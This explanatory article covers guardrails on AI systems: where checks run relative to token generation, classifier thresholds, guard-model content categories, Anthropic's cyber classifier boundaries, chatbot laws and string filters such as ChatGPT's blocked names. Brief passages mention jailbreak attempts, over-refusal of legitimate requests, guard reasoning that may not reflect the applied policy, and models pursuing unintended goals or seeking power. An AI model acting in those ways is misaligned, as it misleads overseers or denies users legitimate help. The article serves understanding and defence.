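# Behavioural guardrails on AI systems: what they constrain and where they sit relative to generation

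## What is a guardrail, and how does a language model produce an answer?

A guardrail is a check that a developer adds around a deployed AI model. It reads the model's input or output, and it can block an answer, replace it or redirect the request. Companies use guardrails to keep chatbots from helping with weapons or encouraging self-harm, and also for less serious purposes, such as keeping a travel company's booking assistant from discussing politics. A guardrail is typically separate software, often an AI model smaller than the one it checks.

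The word "around" depends on the distinction between an AI model and an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, uses GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. GPT-5 is a program that processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A filter that detects and blocks harmful text is part of the system, so the words a ChatGPT user sees may come from the model or from another component.

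### How the model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software that runs the model picks one of them, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Generation is this loop. It stops when the draw lands on a special token that marks the end of the answer. If x stands for everything the model has read and the answer y consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, then

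P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each token becomes part of the model's input for the next one, so the opening words of an answer influence the rest. The full text does not exist until the last token has been generated. Because choosing each token involves a random draw, the same question can produce different answers, and a check that passes one answer does not guarantee that the next will pass.

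The context, x in the formula, includes more than the user's message. It usually begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company running the product places before the conversation, normally out of the user's sight. Then come the earlier turns of the conversation, any documents the system has fetched, and the newest message. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens. Developers train their models to give the system prompt priority, but this only shifts probabilities. An instruction never to discuss a subject makes sentences on that subject less likely but still possible.

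A language model performs a large computation to turn the context into the table of probabilities. Data pass through many layers of connected nodes, and training sets the strength of each connection, called a weight. The weights stay fixed while the model answers, but the numbers that the nodes produce, called activations, change with each token. Deeper layers combine simple patterns into more abstract ones, so the activations hold information about the text that the next token alone does not show. No programmer assigned meanings to the activations, so anyone who wants to read them has to train another small model on examples.

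Reasoning models write working text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then invented a justification for each line. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before answering "coffee bean". The same loop produces the chain of thought and the answer. The chain of thought can improve the answer because it is in the context while the model writes the answer. Many products hide the chain of thought or show only a summary. A check on the model's reasoning could in principle read the chain of thought or the activations underneath it.

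### What counts as a guardrail

Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, define a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a set of objects, for instance the input or output of a model, and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) puts a narrower version into symbols. The model M draws an answer from its learned distribution, and the guardrail G is a function applied to the result:

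y ~ M(y | x), y′ = G(y)

The user receives y′. Under this definition, G acts only after the model has finished. The paper explicitly treats guardrails as separate from the generative process so that researchers can measure their effect independently, which makes the definition as much a convenience for measurement as a description of real products. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against attempts to trick a model, defines guardrails more broadly. Its guardrail returns "allow" or "block" for the prompt, the response or the model's internal features, and it may run before, during or after generation. If it returns "block", a safe stock reply replaces the response. Both papers treat a guardrail as an external check that doesn't change the model's weights, but in *SoK* that check can happen before the response is complete.

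Training can also make a model decline requests without a separate component. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more probable. The result is a trained-in refusal, meaning that for certain requests the most likely next tokens form a polite "no". To the user, this can look exactly like a guardrail's stock reply, but the developer can update or replace a guardrail separately, while a trained-in refusal changes only when the model changes.

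An early experiment shows how a model's trained-in refusals and added guardrails combine. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, tested gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of that period, on equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts. Without guardrails, the model refused 93% of the harmful prompts. With one check on the input and another on the output, the system blocked close to 99% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the helpful ones. The model's own refusals therefore accounted for most of the blocking, and the guardrails caught most of the remaining 7%. The harmful prompts were the highest-scoring ones in a public collection, so these figures are weak evidence about subtler requests, and the model is long out of date.

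Instructions in the system prompt are a third way to constrain a model. A company can write "do not give individual dosing advice" at the top of the context, and this often works. However, *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) points out that prompting cannot guarantee a behaviour and that small changes in wording can alter the response. The instruction is part of the model's input, and nothing checks whether the output follows it.

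Many authors use the word more loosely. Rebedea and colleagues themselves distinguish "embedded" rails, which training puts into the model, from "programmable" rails, which a developer adds at runtime. *ControlNET* (2025) counts fine-tuning and human feedback as "alignment-based guardrails". The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) places guardrails between the user and the model, but describes them as usually working through system prompts. Ramnauth and colleagues apply the term to everything from training to limits on a robot's actions. Other papers define it more narrowly. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) confines guardrails to the stage at which users interact with a deployed model, and *DT-Guard* (2026) calls them runtime safety layers for user inputs and model outputs. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026)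 refers instead to internal and external safeguards.

The choice of definition affects the common claim that guardrails sit around generation and do not change the model's reasoning. If human-feedback training counts as a guardrail, the claim is false by definition, because that training changes the computation that produces the answer. The narrow sense, in which a guardrail is an added check, is better to work with because evidence can then settle the claim. The term "trained-in refusal" covers the rest.

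### Origins

The first guardrails for language models grew out of the moderation of online comments. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI's classifier for text going into and coming out of its models, which scored eight categories, including hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content involving minors. In October 2023 the chip maker NVIDIA presented NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit that sits between user and model. It checks the user's message before the model responds, then checks the response before the user receives it. Two months later Meta released Llama Guard, a language model of about seven billion parameters (the adjustable weights) that labels a conversation "safe" or "unsafe". *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) explained that Meta built a new model instead of simply reusing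 comment-moderation tools because those tools did not distinguish the risk in what a user asks from the risk in what an AI answers, each enforced one fixed policy, outsiders could not retrain them, and they used small models. According to *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), NeMo Guardrails now also covers the documents a system retrieves and the actions it executes, and Meta runs a newer set of checks, LlamaFirewall, that includes one for inspecting an agent's reasoning.

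### One request, from submission to display

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers a health assistant built on a rented language model. A customer writes, "My mother is 75 and takes warfarin. She missed last night's tablet. Should she take two tonight?" Warfarin is a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding. The question is ordinary, but it concerns the dose of a risky drug and asks about taking more than the prescribed amount, both of which checks tend to screen for.

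When the customer presses "send", the system assembles the context: the pharmacy's system prompt, any earlier messages, and the question. An input check can run at this point, before the model generates any tokens. Wang and colleagues note that blocking a request here also saves the computation needed to generate an answer. The drawback is that the check has only the question to go on, and a worried daughter and a person planning an overdose may use much the same words.

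The model then processes the context, producing activations at every token. A check can read these activations while the model runs if the check's operator has access to the model's internals. The company that hosts the model has this access. The pharmacy chain only sends text to the model and receives text back over the internet, so it has to rely on checks that read text.

A reasoning model now writes its chain of thought, perhaps noting the patient's age, the missed tablet and the risk of bleeding. A check can read this text before the model begins its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such monitoring as an effective way to spot flawed or harmful reasoning, but adds that it can be unreliable.

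The working may lead to a tool call, which is a request, written as text in a fixed format, to run a program, search a database or send a message. The surrounding software carries it out. Here the model might request the mother's prescription record. One check can run before the software carries out the request, and another can run on the returned record before it is added to the context and generation resumes. This cycle may repeat several times for a single question. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform names four points where checks can intervene: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The tool call and tool response points apply only to agents, meaning models set up to pursue a task with tools, and Microsoft still labels them a preview.

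Many products display the answer while the model is still writing it, and a streaming check examines the text piece by piece. If the answer begins "No, she should not take", the check must either judge that fragment or wait for more text, and the customer may already be reading during the wait. Other products take the safer approach of withholding the answer until an output check has examined all of it. That check has the full text to work with, but the customer sees the answer later.

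Advice can pass a guardrail's check and still be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses warfarin as an example, with a 75-year-old patient who has kidney disease and a history of falls. Even an experienced doctor needs time and care to judge whether an answer about her is right. Some guardrails try to check facts. In the version that Rebedea and colleagues tested, a language model received a source text and an answer, and had to judge whether the text supported the answer. It was right in about 80% of cases. An error rate of about 20% is high for medical questions, and the check also depends on the quality of the source text.

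The last checkpoint comes after the customer has read the answer. Companies keep logs of conversations, and software or staff can search them for patterns that aren't visible in a single exchange, such as one account asking about lethal doses of many different drugs. The company can then suspend the account or revise a rule, but it cannot take back the answer, so this kind of review is a borderline case of a guardrail. It is often hard to find out how many of these checkpoints a product uses, because developers vary widely in how much they disclose.

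### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

At most of these points the check is a classifier, a model that scores how strongly its input matches a category such as self-harm, usually from 0 to 1. The operator sets a threshold, and the guardrail flags any input that scores above it. It can wrongly flag a legitimate exchange, which is a false positive, or let a restricted one through, which is a false negative. Google's guidance for developers recommends adjusting the threshold to find an acceptable balance between the two errors.

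Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, or 40 in every 100,000. To see what the adjustment does, suppose a classifier scores 100,000 messages, 40 of which contain self-harm content. The following counts are based on invented scores.

| Threshold | Self-harm messages flagged | Self-harm messages missed (false negatives) | Legitimate messages flagged (false positives) |
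|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28 | 12 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 4 | 1,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 catches eight more of the messages the operator is looking for. It also flags 900 more people who wrote something harmless, quite possibly including the customer with the warfarin question. The false positive rate, the share of legitimate messages that the classifier flags, rises from 0.1% to 1%. Even at 1%, more than 96% of all flags are wrong, because legitimate messages outnumber the others by about 2,500 to one.

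The better threshold depends on what the system does after a flag. If it adds a helpline number beneath the answer, 900 extra flags do little harm and eight extra catches may matter a great deal. If it refuses to answer, 900 people go without information they had good reason to ask for. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer needs a classifier whose scores separate the two groups more cleanly.

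## What do guardrails constrain?

Someone has to decide what a classifier should look for before anyone can set its threshold. Companies that publish guard models, which are classifiers anyone can install beside their own chatbot, supply general lists of harmful content. Developers of the most capable models add narrower restrictions against severe misuse. Businesses that deploy a model set limits for their own products. Developers and legislators also impose protections for users, especially minors and people at risk of self-harm.

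### General content categories

Llama Guard 4, the current version of Meta's guard model, has 12 billion parameters and reads images as well as text. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 default categories, the same ones Meta used to train the previous version. According to NVIDIA, which hosts a copy of the model, Meta took 13 of them from the safety taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium, and added one for the abuse of code-running tools. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, defines nine categories.

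| Subject | Llama Guard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Violent crimes | "Violent", which also covers depictions of violence |
| Weapons | Own category for weapons of mass destruction; unlicensed firearms count as non-violent crime | Part of "Violent" |
| Other crime | Non-violent crimes | Non-violent illegal acts |
| Sex | Three categories: sex crimes, child exploitation, sexual content | One category |
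| Self-harm | Includes disordered eating | Includes dangerous activities that could cause serious injury |
| Hate | Hatred or negative stereotypes about protected groups | Part of "Unethical acts", together with insults, harassment and extremism |
| Defamation | Own category, for verifiably false claims about living people | Part of "Unethical acts" |
| Personal information | Privacy | Personally identifiable information |
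| Creative works | Intellectual property | Copyright violation |
| Financial, medical or legal advice | Specialized advice | No category |
| Elections | False information about how, when or where to vote | No separate category |
| Politics in general | No category | Politically sensitive topics |
| Abuse of code-running tools | Code interpreter abuse | No separate category |
| Attempts to override the model's instructions | No category | "Jailbreak", for inputs only |

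The lists agree on most crime, sexual content and self-harm, and differ most on advice and politics. Llama Guard's default list covers medical advice, even when it is sound. It could therefore flag an answer telling the pharmacy's customer not to double her mother's warfarin dose, which is the kind of answer the pharmacy's assistant is meant to give. Meta lets operators rewrite the categories, and the pharmacy would need to do so. Qwen3Guard has no category that covers the answer.

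The Qwen Team defines Qwen3Guard's political category narrowly, as the deliberate creation or spread of demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, where this could deceive the public or cause social harm. The model appears to flag more than that. *TWGuard* (2026), which tested guard models on Taiwanese material, counted 21 false positives from Qwen3Guard, 18 of them on political topics. Many were general discussions of public figures with no manipulative intent. The sample is small, and the annotators applied a Taiwanese standard of normal civic talk. Still, a prompt that merely discusses a politician doesn't meet the written definition, so training seems to have produced a broader rule than the written one.

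*SingGuard* (2026), another guard model, has a deliberately broad political category that includes advocacy of fundamental change to a political system, illegal protests, and insults or "malicious caricature" aimed at officials. Much of this is lawful speech in many countries. An operator who installs a published guard model adopts its developers' view of what people may discuss, unless the operator edits the list of categories.

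Qwen3Guard also grades severity, with a "controversial" level between "safe" and "unsafe" for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. Strict mode treats controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. The Qwen Team tested both modes on public collections of labelled prompts, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a classifier misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones. The largest version scored 69 in strict mode and 83 in loose mode on a collection called ToxicChat, but 91 in strict mode and 76 in loose mode on another called Aegis. The model was the same throughout, but the people who labelled Aegis had applied a stricter standard than those who labelled ToxicChat. A guard model's score on such a test therefore depends partly on how closely its policy matches that of the test's makers.

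### Severe misuse

General lists sort content by subject. Developers of frontier models, the most capable available, also consider how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, so their restrictions differ between models. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which covers Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, describes classifiers in four areas.

In cybersecurity, the classifiers screen for requests such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), searching compiled programs for flaws, and penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test its defences). Users can still scan source code for flaws and write secure code.

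The biology classifiers also cover neighbouring parts of chemistry. On Opus 5.5, they apply to dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and flagged requests go to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic added them because Opus 5.5 is better at biology than its predecessor. Opus 5 doesn't divert such requests, although it has safeguards similar to those of the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 still answers everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means.

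A third set of classifiers, also on Opus 5.5 but not on Opus 5, restricts a small range of work on building frontier language models. Anthropic's example is writing kernels (the low-level programs that run calculations) for certain AI chips. Anthropic expects the classifiers not to affect the vast majority of ordinary machine-learning work.

The remaining classifiers guard against distillation, in which someone trains one model on the output of another. They block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, such as requests for a verbatim copy of its chain of thought, but a user can still ask "why did you do that?" and get an explanation. Here the developer is restricting who can build comparable models, and how easily. Neither a chip kernel nor a copied chain of thought about a homework problem would harm its reader, and no general content list would flag either.

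### Four categories of cybersecurity request

Cybersecurity is the clearest example of how hard these boundaries are to draw, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. In July 2026, Anthropic published detailed boundaries for the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, sorting requests into four categories.

| Category | Two examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing ransomware; tampering with logs to hide an intrusion | Block all |
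| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing an exploit | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw; analysing logs after an incident | Allow, apart from false positives |

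Requests about the same few lines of code can fall into different categories. If a web server has a flaw, fixing it once someone has identified it is benign. Finding it is low-risk dual use if other widely available models or tools could find it too, and high-risk if they could not. Writing an exploit for it is high-risk, and building that exploit into malware is prohibited.

The main change along the way is how much attackers benefit relative to defenders. Repairing a flaw helps defenders almost exclusively. Finding one helps both sides, but Anthropic argues that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix. If other models can find the flaw anyway, blocking Fable 5 would deprive defenders of a tool and do little to stop attackers. The boundary therefore moves over time. Finding a type of flaw that only Fable 5 can find today becomes low-risk once competing models can find it too, even though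 the request is the same.

In penetration testing, a hired tester and a criminal may take exactly the same steps, but the tester has the system owner's permission. A classifier that reads text cannot verify that permission. Anthropic therefore blocks this work for general users, and runs a programme that lets organisations verify themselves to gain wider access on some models.

Similar tasks can also fall at opposite ends of the scale. Taking malware apart and debugging it both require a careful reading of malicious code, but the first is benign because it shows a defender what an attack does, while the second is prohibited because it makes the attack work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, including methods of evading detection. It prohibits them anyway because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. The categories therefore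 reflect a judgement about severity as well as about who benefits.

These classifiers don't cover fraud that doesn't involve malware, cheating in video games, or bypassing CAPTCHAs. Other classifiers cover some of these, and Anthropic doesn't consider the rest harmful. Anthropic also doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompt, because it publishes system prompts itself, but *SingGuard* lists system prompt extraction as a safety risk.

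### The deploying business's own limits

A business may want to block content that is harmless in general but unsuitable for its product. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the examples of a video game forum that classifies posts about cheating and a review site that screens for reviews that are probably fake. Topic limits, such as the travel company's ban on politics, serve the same purpose.

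The workplace chat service Slack publishes a fuller set of limits for its AI features. At the strictest setting, its personal data filters aim to block the profiling of individual employees, including their performance and protected characteristics such as race or religion. A user who asks Slackbot, the built-in assistant, to name their most unproductive coworker gets a polite refusal and perhaps a suggestion to ask something else. The default setting covers more familiar problems, such as hate speech, sexual content and attempts to manipulate the assistant. An administrator can switch these filters off, for instance if they block legitimate policy questions.

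Slack's other guardrails mostly address problems other than offensive content. A format check confirms that the output has the structure the software expects, and a filter on web addresses aims to prevent phishing. Slack applies what it calls content thresholds to prevent hallucinations, which are invented statements that a model presents as fact. Grounding checks, like the fact check in the NeMo Guardrails experiment, serve the same purpose. Slack also counts safety instructions in the prompt as guardrails, in the looser sense of the word.

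For the pharmacy, such limits may matter more than any general list. The pharmacy could restrict the assistant to questions about medicines, allow it to discuss a prescription only with the patient or an authorised relative, and require every statement about dosage to match an approved leaflet. A bank would need an entirely different set of checks.

### Protecting the user

Most of the restrictions described so far concern the content of a request or an answer, regardless of the user. Protective guardrails also depend on who the user is. Romantic role-play that a developer permits for adults may be prohibited for a 14-year-old, so the system has to estimate the user's age before it can apply the right rule.

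OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) described a system under development to predict whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. Users it classifies as under 18 get a version with less graphic content, less sexual, romantic or violent role-play, and fewer viral challenges and extreme beauty ideals. Users whose age is uncertain also get this version, so errors mostly affect adults misclassified as minors. Adults can verify their age to leave the under-18 version.

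Guardrails for self-harm need to do more than block requests, because refusing to talk to someone who confides that they feel suicidal could do harm. That person needs a different response from someone who asks for a method. OpenAI's test categories accordingly separate self-harm intent from self-harm instructions. As of October 2025, the company used a router, software that chooses which model answers, to send conversations showing acute distress to models it considered better suited to them. It also trained its models to calm such conversations and point people to crisis services. OpenAI may notify a parent if software and trained reviewers detect signs of serious self-harm by a teenager whose account is linked to the parent's.

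### From a written policy to a working check

Software cannot enforce an instruction such as "Do not encourage self-harm" until someone turns it into a procedure. The simplest procedure is a fixed rule, such as a blocklist or a format check. OpenAI, for example, uses blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to help detect known child abuse material. Fixed rules are fast and predictable, but they can only cover what a programmer can specify in advance.

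When a constraint depends on meaning, developers usually train a classifier on examples. To train Qwen3Guard, the Qwen Team divided its policy into narrow subcategories, wrote or collected a few starting prompts for each, and had language models generate many more. It also generated pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with nearly the same wording, such as one asking how to make a bomb and one asking how to make a cake, so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as suspicious. Because models with safety training rarely write harmful answers, the team used models without that training to generate them. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, with a small set of human labels as a reference. After translation into 15 more languages, the training set held over 1.19 million examples.

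Choices outside the written policy can change what a classifier flags. In preliminary experiments, doubling the share of safe examples led the classifier to pass borderline prompts it had previously flagged. The team used this effect to build its "controversial" level. It trained a strict model and a lenient one, ran both on examples neither had seen, and labelled an example controversial when they disagreed. The policy defines the level by disagreement between applications, but the labels come from disagreement between two classifiers. The two kinds of disagreement may often coincide, but the procedure does not guarantee it.

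As OpenAI points out, a classifier trained this way is never given the policy. It infers a boundary from labelled examples, so changing the policy requires new examples and retraining. In October 2025, OpenAI released an alternative, gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes that anyone can download. The operator gives the model a written policy and the text to judge, and the model writes a chain of thought about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. If the pharmacy decided that its assistant may explain what to do about one missed tablet but may not suggest a new dose, an employee could add that rule to the policy and test it the same day.

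Other guard models have adopted parts of this approach. Meta trained Llama Guard on fixed categories, but operators put the category descriptions in the model's input and can change them. *SingGuard* also takes the current policy as an input, so operators can apply custom rules without retraining.

A model can read a policy and still misapply it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every verdict matched the reference labels. The larger model succeeded in 46.3% of cases, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it was made from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. This measure is harsh. With five policies, for example, a model with an independent 86% chance of judging each one correctly would get all five right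 only 47% of the time. Even so, an operator with many interacting rules should expect frequent mistakes.

OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that it costs less to run. For biology and self-harm, it therefore uses small classifiers to pick out relevant content and Safety Reasoner to examine it. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power. The written reasoning lets the operator see how the model reached a verdict, but OpenAI warns that it may contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply. An auditor can therefore use it as a clue to what went wrong, but not as a record of the rule the model followed.

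### What the law requires

Most of these constraints are company policy, but the European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out one way to meet those duties. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would concern only about 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign the code must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

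If a risk is unacceptable, a signatory must take "appropriate" measures that withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The chapter's examples include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting who can use it. A signatory could therefore comply without filtering if its other measures were sufficient. It must also tell the EU's AI Office which measures it uses, their limitations, and the topics on which it intends the model to refuse. The chapter requires signatories to justify their choice of constraints but does not prescribe a list of forbidden content.

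California's law, *CA SB243*, is more specific but applies to a narrower class of products. Operators may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to crisis services, and operators must publish the protocol's details. The law does not name a technique, but the law firm ZwillGen thinks it may in practice require real-time detection in both prompts and answers. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued. People can sue for damages of at least $1,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

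On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law, SB 1119, which replaces the earlier provisions on minors. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege in a lawsuit that the chatbot gave him information about methods, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). OpenAI publicly supported the bill.

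From January 2027, operators of companion chatbots in California must either determine users' ages or apply the law's child protections to everyone. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* lists the duties of operators that admit children, including a risk assessment, a crisis protocol, parental controls and a default limit of two hours' use a day. The time limit applies regardless of what the chatbot says. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it exempts certain customer service bots, so it probably wouldn't cover the pharmacy's assistant.

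Neither the EU chapter nor the two Californian laws require a general-purpose chatbot to filter insults, adult sexual content or specialised advice. If a chatbot filters them, the more likely reason is the company's own policy.

### What guardrails mostly leave alone

Guardrails usually let false statements through. Llama Guard's categories cover them only in defamation and voting procedures, and Qwen3Guard's cover them mainly in politics. If the pharmacy's assistant gave the wrong advice about a missed warfarin tablet, Qwen3Guard would have no category for the error. Llama Guard might flag the answer as medical advice, but it would flag the correct answer too, because the category depends on the answer's subject, not its quality. A grounding check against the approved leaflet would help only if the leaflet covered missed tablets.

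A guard model is also poorly suited to checking facts from memory. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on about 4,000 short factual questions without web access, and the larger version answered 14% correctly and 82% incorrectly. OpenAI does not intend the model for that use, but the result shows that a good classifier of harmful content may know little about other subjects.

Neither general list covers flattery, so telling a user that a weak business plan is brilliant breaks no rule. SB 1119 addresses it for children. The National Law Review's *NO MORE ENDLESS SCROLLING* explains that operators must take reasonable measures against praise that is out of proportion to the context and against encouraging emotional dependence. A classifier for such praise would have to judge whether it was deserved, which is much harder than recognising an insult.

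Similarly, the EU chapter counts large-scale manipulation among its four specified risks, but neither general list has a category for it, and none of Anthropic's four areas of severe misuse covers it. A message that pushes a reader towards a political view or a purchase can consist entirely of true, polite sentences. Its harm may depend on how many people receive it and what they know about its origin, and checking a single exchange reveals neither.

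Guardrails have less control over the model's judgement and aims. An assistant may recommend a reckless investment, overlook the obvious question or pursue a goal that its developer never intended, all in acceptable language. The EU chapter lists resistance to goal changes and power-seeking among the tendencies providers should consider, but it treats them as properties of the model that providers have to investigate by testing the model itself. A guardrail can stop a particular harmful answer or action that results from a bad aim, but the aim stays in the model and can influence later answers, which may not fall into any restricted category.

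## How do guardrails check text before, during and after an answer?

Developers check text before, during and after generation with tools that range from lists of forbidden words to language models trained to evaluate partial answers.

### Fixed rules and string filters

A string filter is a blocklist of words or phrases. Regular expressions extend this to patterns, such as the run of digits in a national identity number. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes both in Guard, a guardrail built for a family of Polish language models. Guard is a program that every message passes through on its way between the user and the model, in both directions. One component blocks slurs and other banned expressions. Another finds names, addresses and phone numbers and replaces them with placeholders, so the rest of the message can go through.

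In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not say "David Mayer", a name blocked by a string filter. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that any mention of the name ended the chat with an error message such as "I'm unable to produce a response". At least five other names had the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. The names caused no errors when developers used OpenAI's models through its API, so the block was in the ChatGPT product, not the model. The filter evidently checked answers, because 404 Media found that the error appeared even when the name in its normal spelling would have occurred only in the answer.

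OpenAI did not explain the list. According to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, the company said a tool had mistakenly flagged David Mayer's name for privacy protection, and it declined to discuss individual cases. Ars Technica traced the practice to Hood, who threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been imprisoned for bribery. Turley had also complained publicly about an invented accusation. Such threats and complaints are a plausible but incomplete explanation, because the name of Mark Walters, who did sue OpenAI for defamation, caused no error. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* treats the reasons each name was on the list as speculation.

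A string filter reliably catches an exact match, which may be all a company under legal threat wants. But it can't distinguish one David Mayer from another, or a defamatory sentence from a class register. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list, and that a blocked name on a web page could stop ChatGPT from processing the page. If the pharmacy from the earlier example filtered its assistant's answers for "take two tablets", the filter would miss "double the dose" and block "never take two tablets".

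### How a guard model turns moderation into text generation

Telling those two sentences apart requires a check that responds to meaning. Guard models can do this because they are language models, like the chatbot they check. Llama Guard's input has four parts: a written policy with numbered categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. The model then continues the text. Its first token must be "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories that the text violates.

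The operator does not have to accept the word the guard would write. The probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as the score:

s = P("unsafe" | policy, task, conversation)

Suppose the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.35 and "safe" nearly all the rest. Its written verdict would be "safe", but an operator using a threshold of 0.3 would flag the text. To get a separate score for one category, Inan and colleagues put only that category in the policy and ran the guard again.

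The instruction about whether to judge the user or the assistant matters because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In Inan and colleagues' example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The guard should write "safe" when told to judge the user, and "unsafe", along with the category for criminal planning, when told to judge the assistant.

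To train the guard, the team took opening prompts from a collection published by Anthropic and had a Llama model write answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, the staff who try to make its models fail, labelled each prompt and each answer separately. This produced 13,997 pairs, and the team used three quarters of them for training. The set is small by current standards, and only 89 of the prompts concerned suicide or self-harm.

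The team also altered the examples so that the guard would learn to follow the supplied policy instead of memorising one. In some copies, it deleted policy categories the text did not violate and kept the label. In others, it deleted every category the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". A request for help with a burglary was therefore labelled "safe" if the supplied policy had no category for crime. Without such examples, a guard could learn that burglary is always "unsafe" and ignore an operator's edits to the list.

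Qwen3Guard's standard version, Qwen3Guard-Gen, works in much the same way. When it judges an answer, it also writes a line on whether the answer is a refusal. An operator can use that line to tell which safe answers are refusals and which help with the request.

### What an input check can and cannot know

An input check has the context but not the answer, which will depend partly on a random draw. In principle, it therefore ought to estimate an average over all possible answers:

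risk(x) = Σ P(y | x) · h(x, y)

Here x is the context, y runs over the possible answers, and h is 1 if an answer would be harmful and 0 if not. By this measure, a request for a dangerous recipe has a low risk if the model would almost certainly refuse, and a bland question has a high risk if the model tends to give harmful answers to it. Guard models learn from labels that people or other models gave to the request itself, rather than computing this sum. Judging the request is a different and easier task.

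The written policies for inputs and outputs reflect this difference. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the input policy is meant to identify queries that raise potentially harmful topics or try to draw out an unsafe answer, while the output policy is meant to flag content that delivers harmful information or advice. The customer who asks whether her mother should take two warfarin tablets tonight has arguably raised a harmful topic, but the reply "No, she should not" delivers nothing harmful.

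Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, measured how seeing the answer affects a guard's accuracy. They gave the smallest Qwen3Guard-Gen model prompts that sounded dangerous but were harmless, first alone and then with answers from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. GPT-5 judged the results. Wrongful refusals averaged 26.2% when the guard saw only the prompt and 17.1% when it also saw the answer. The share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded fell from 55.7% to 30.3%. In this experiment, the extra information therefore reduced both kinds of error, which moving a threshold cannot do.

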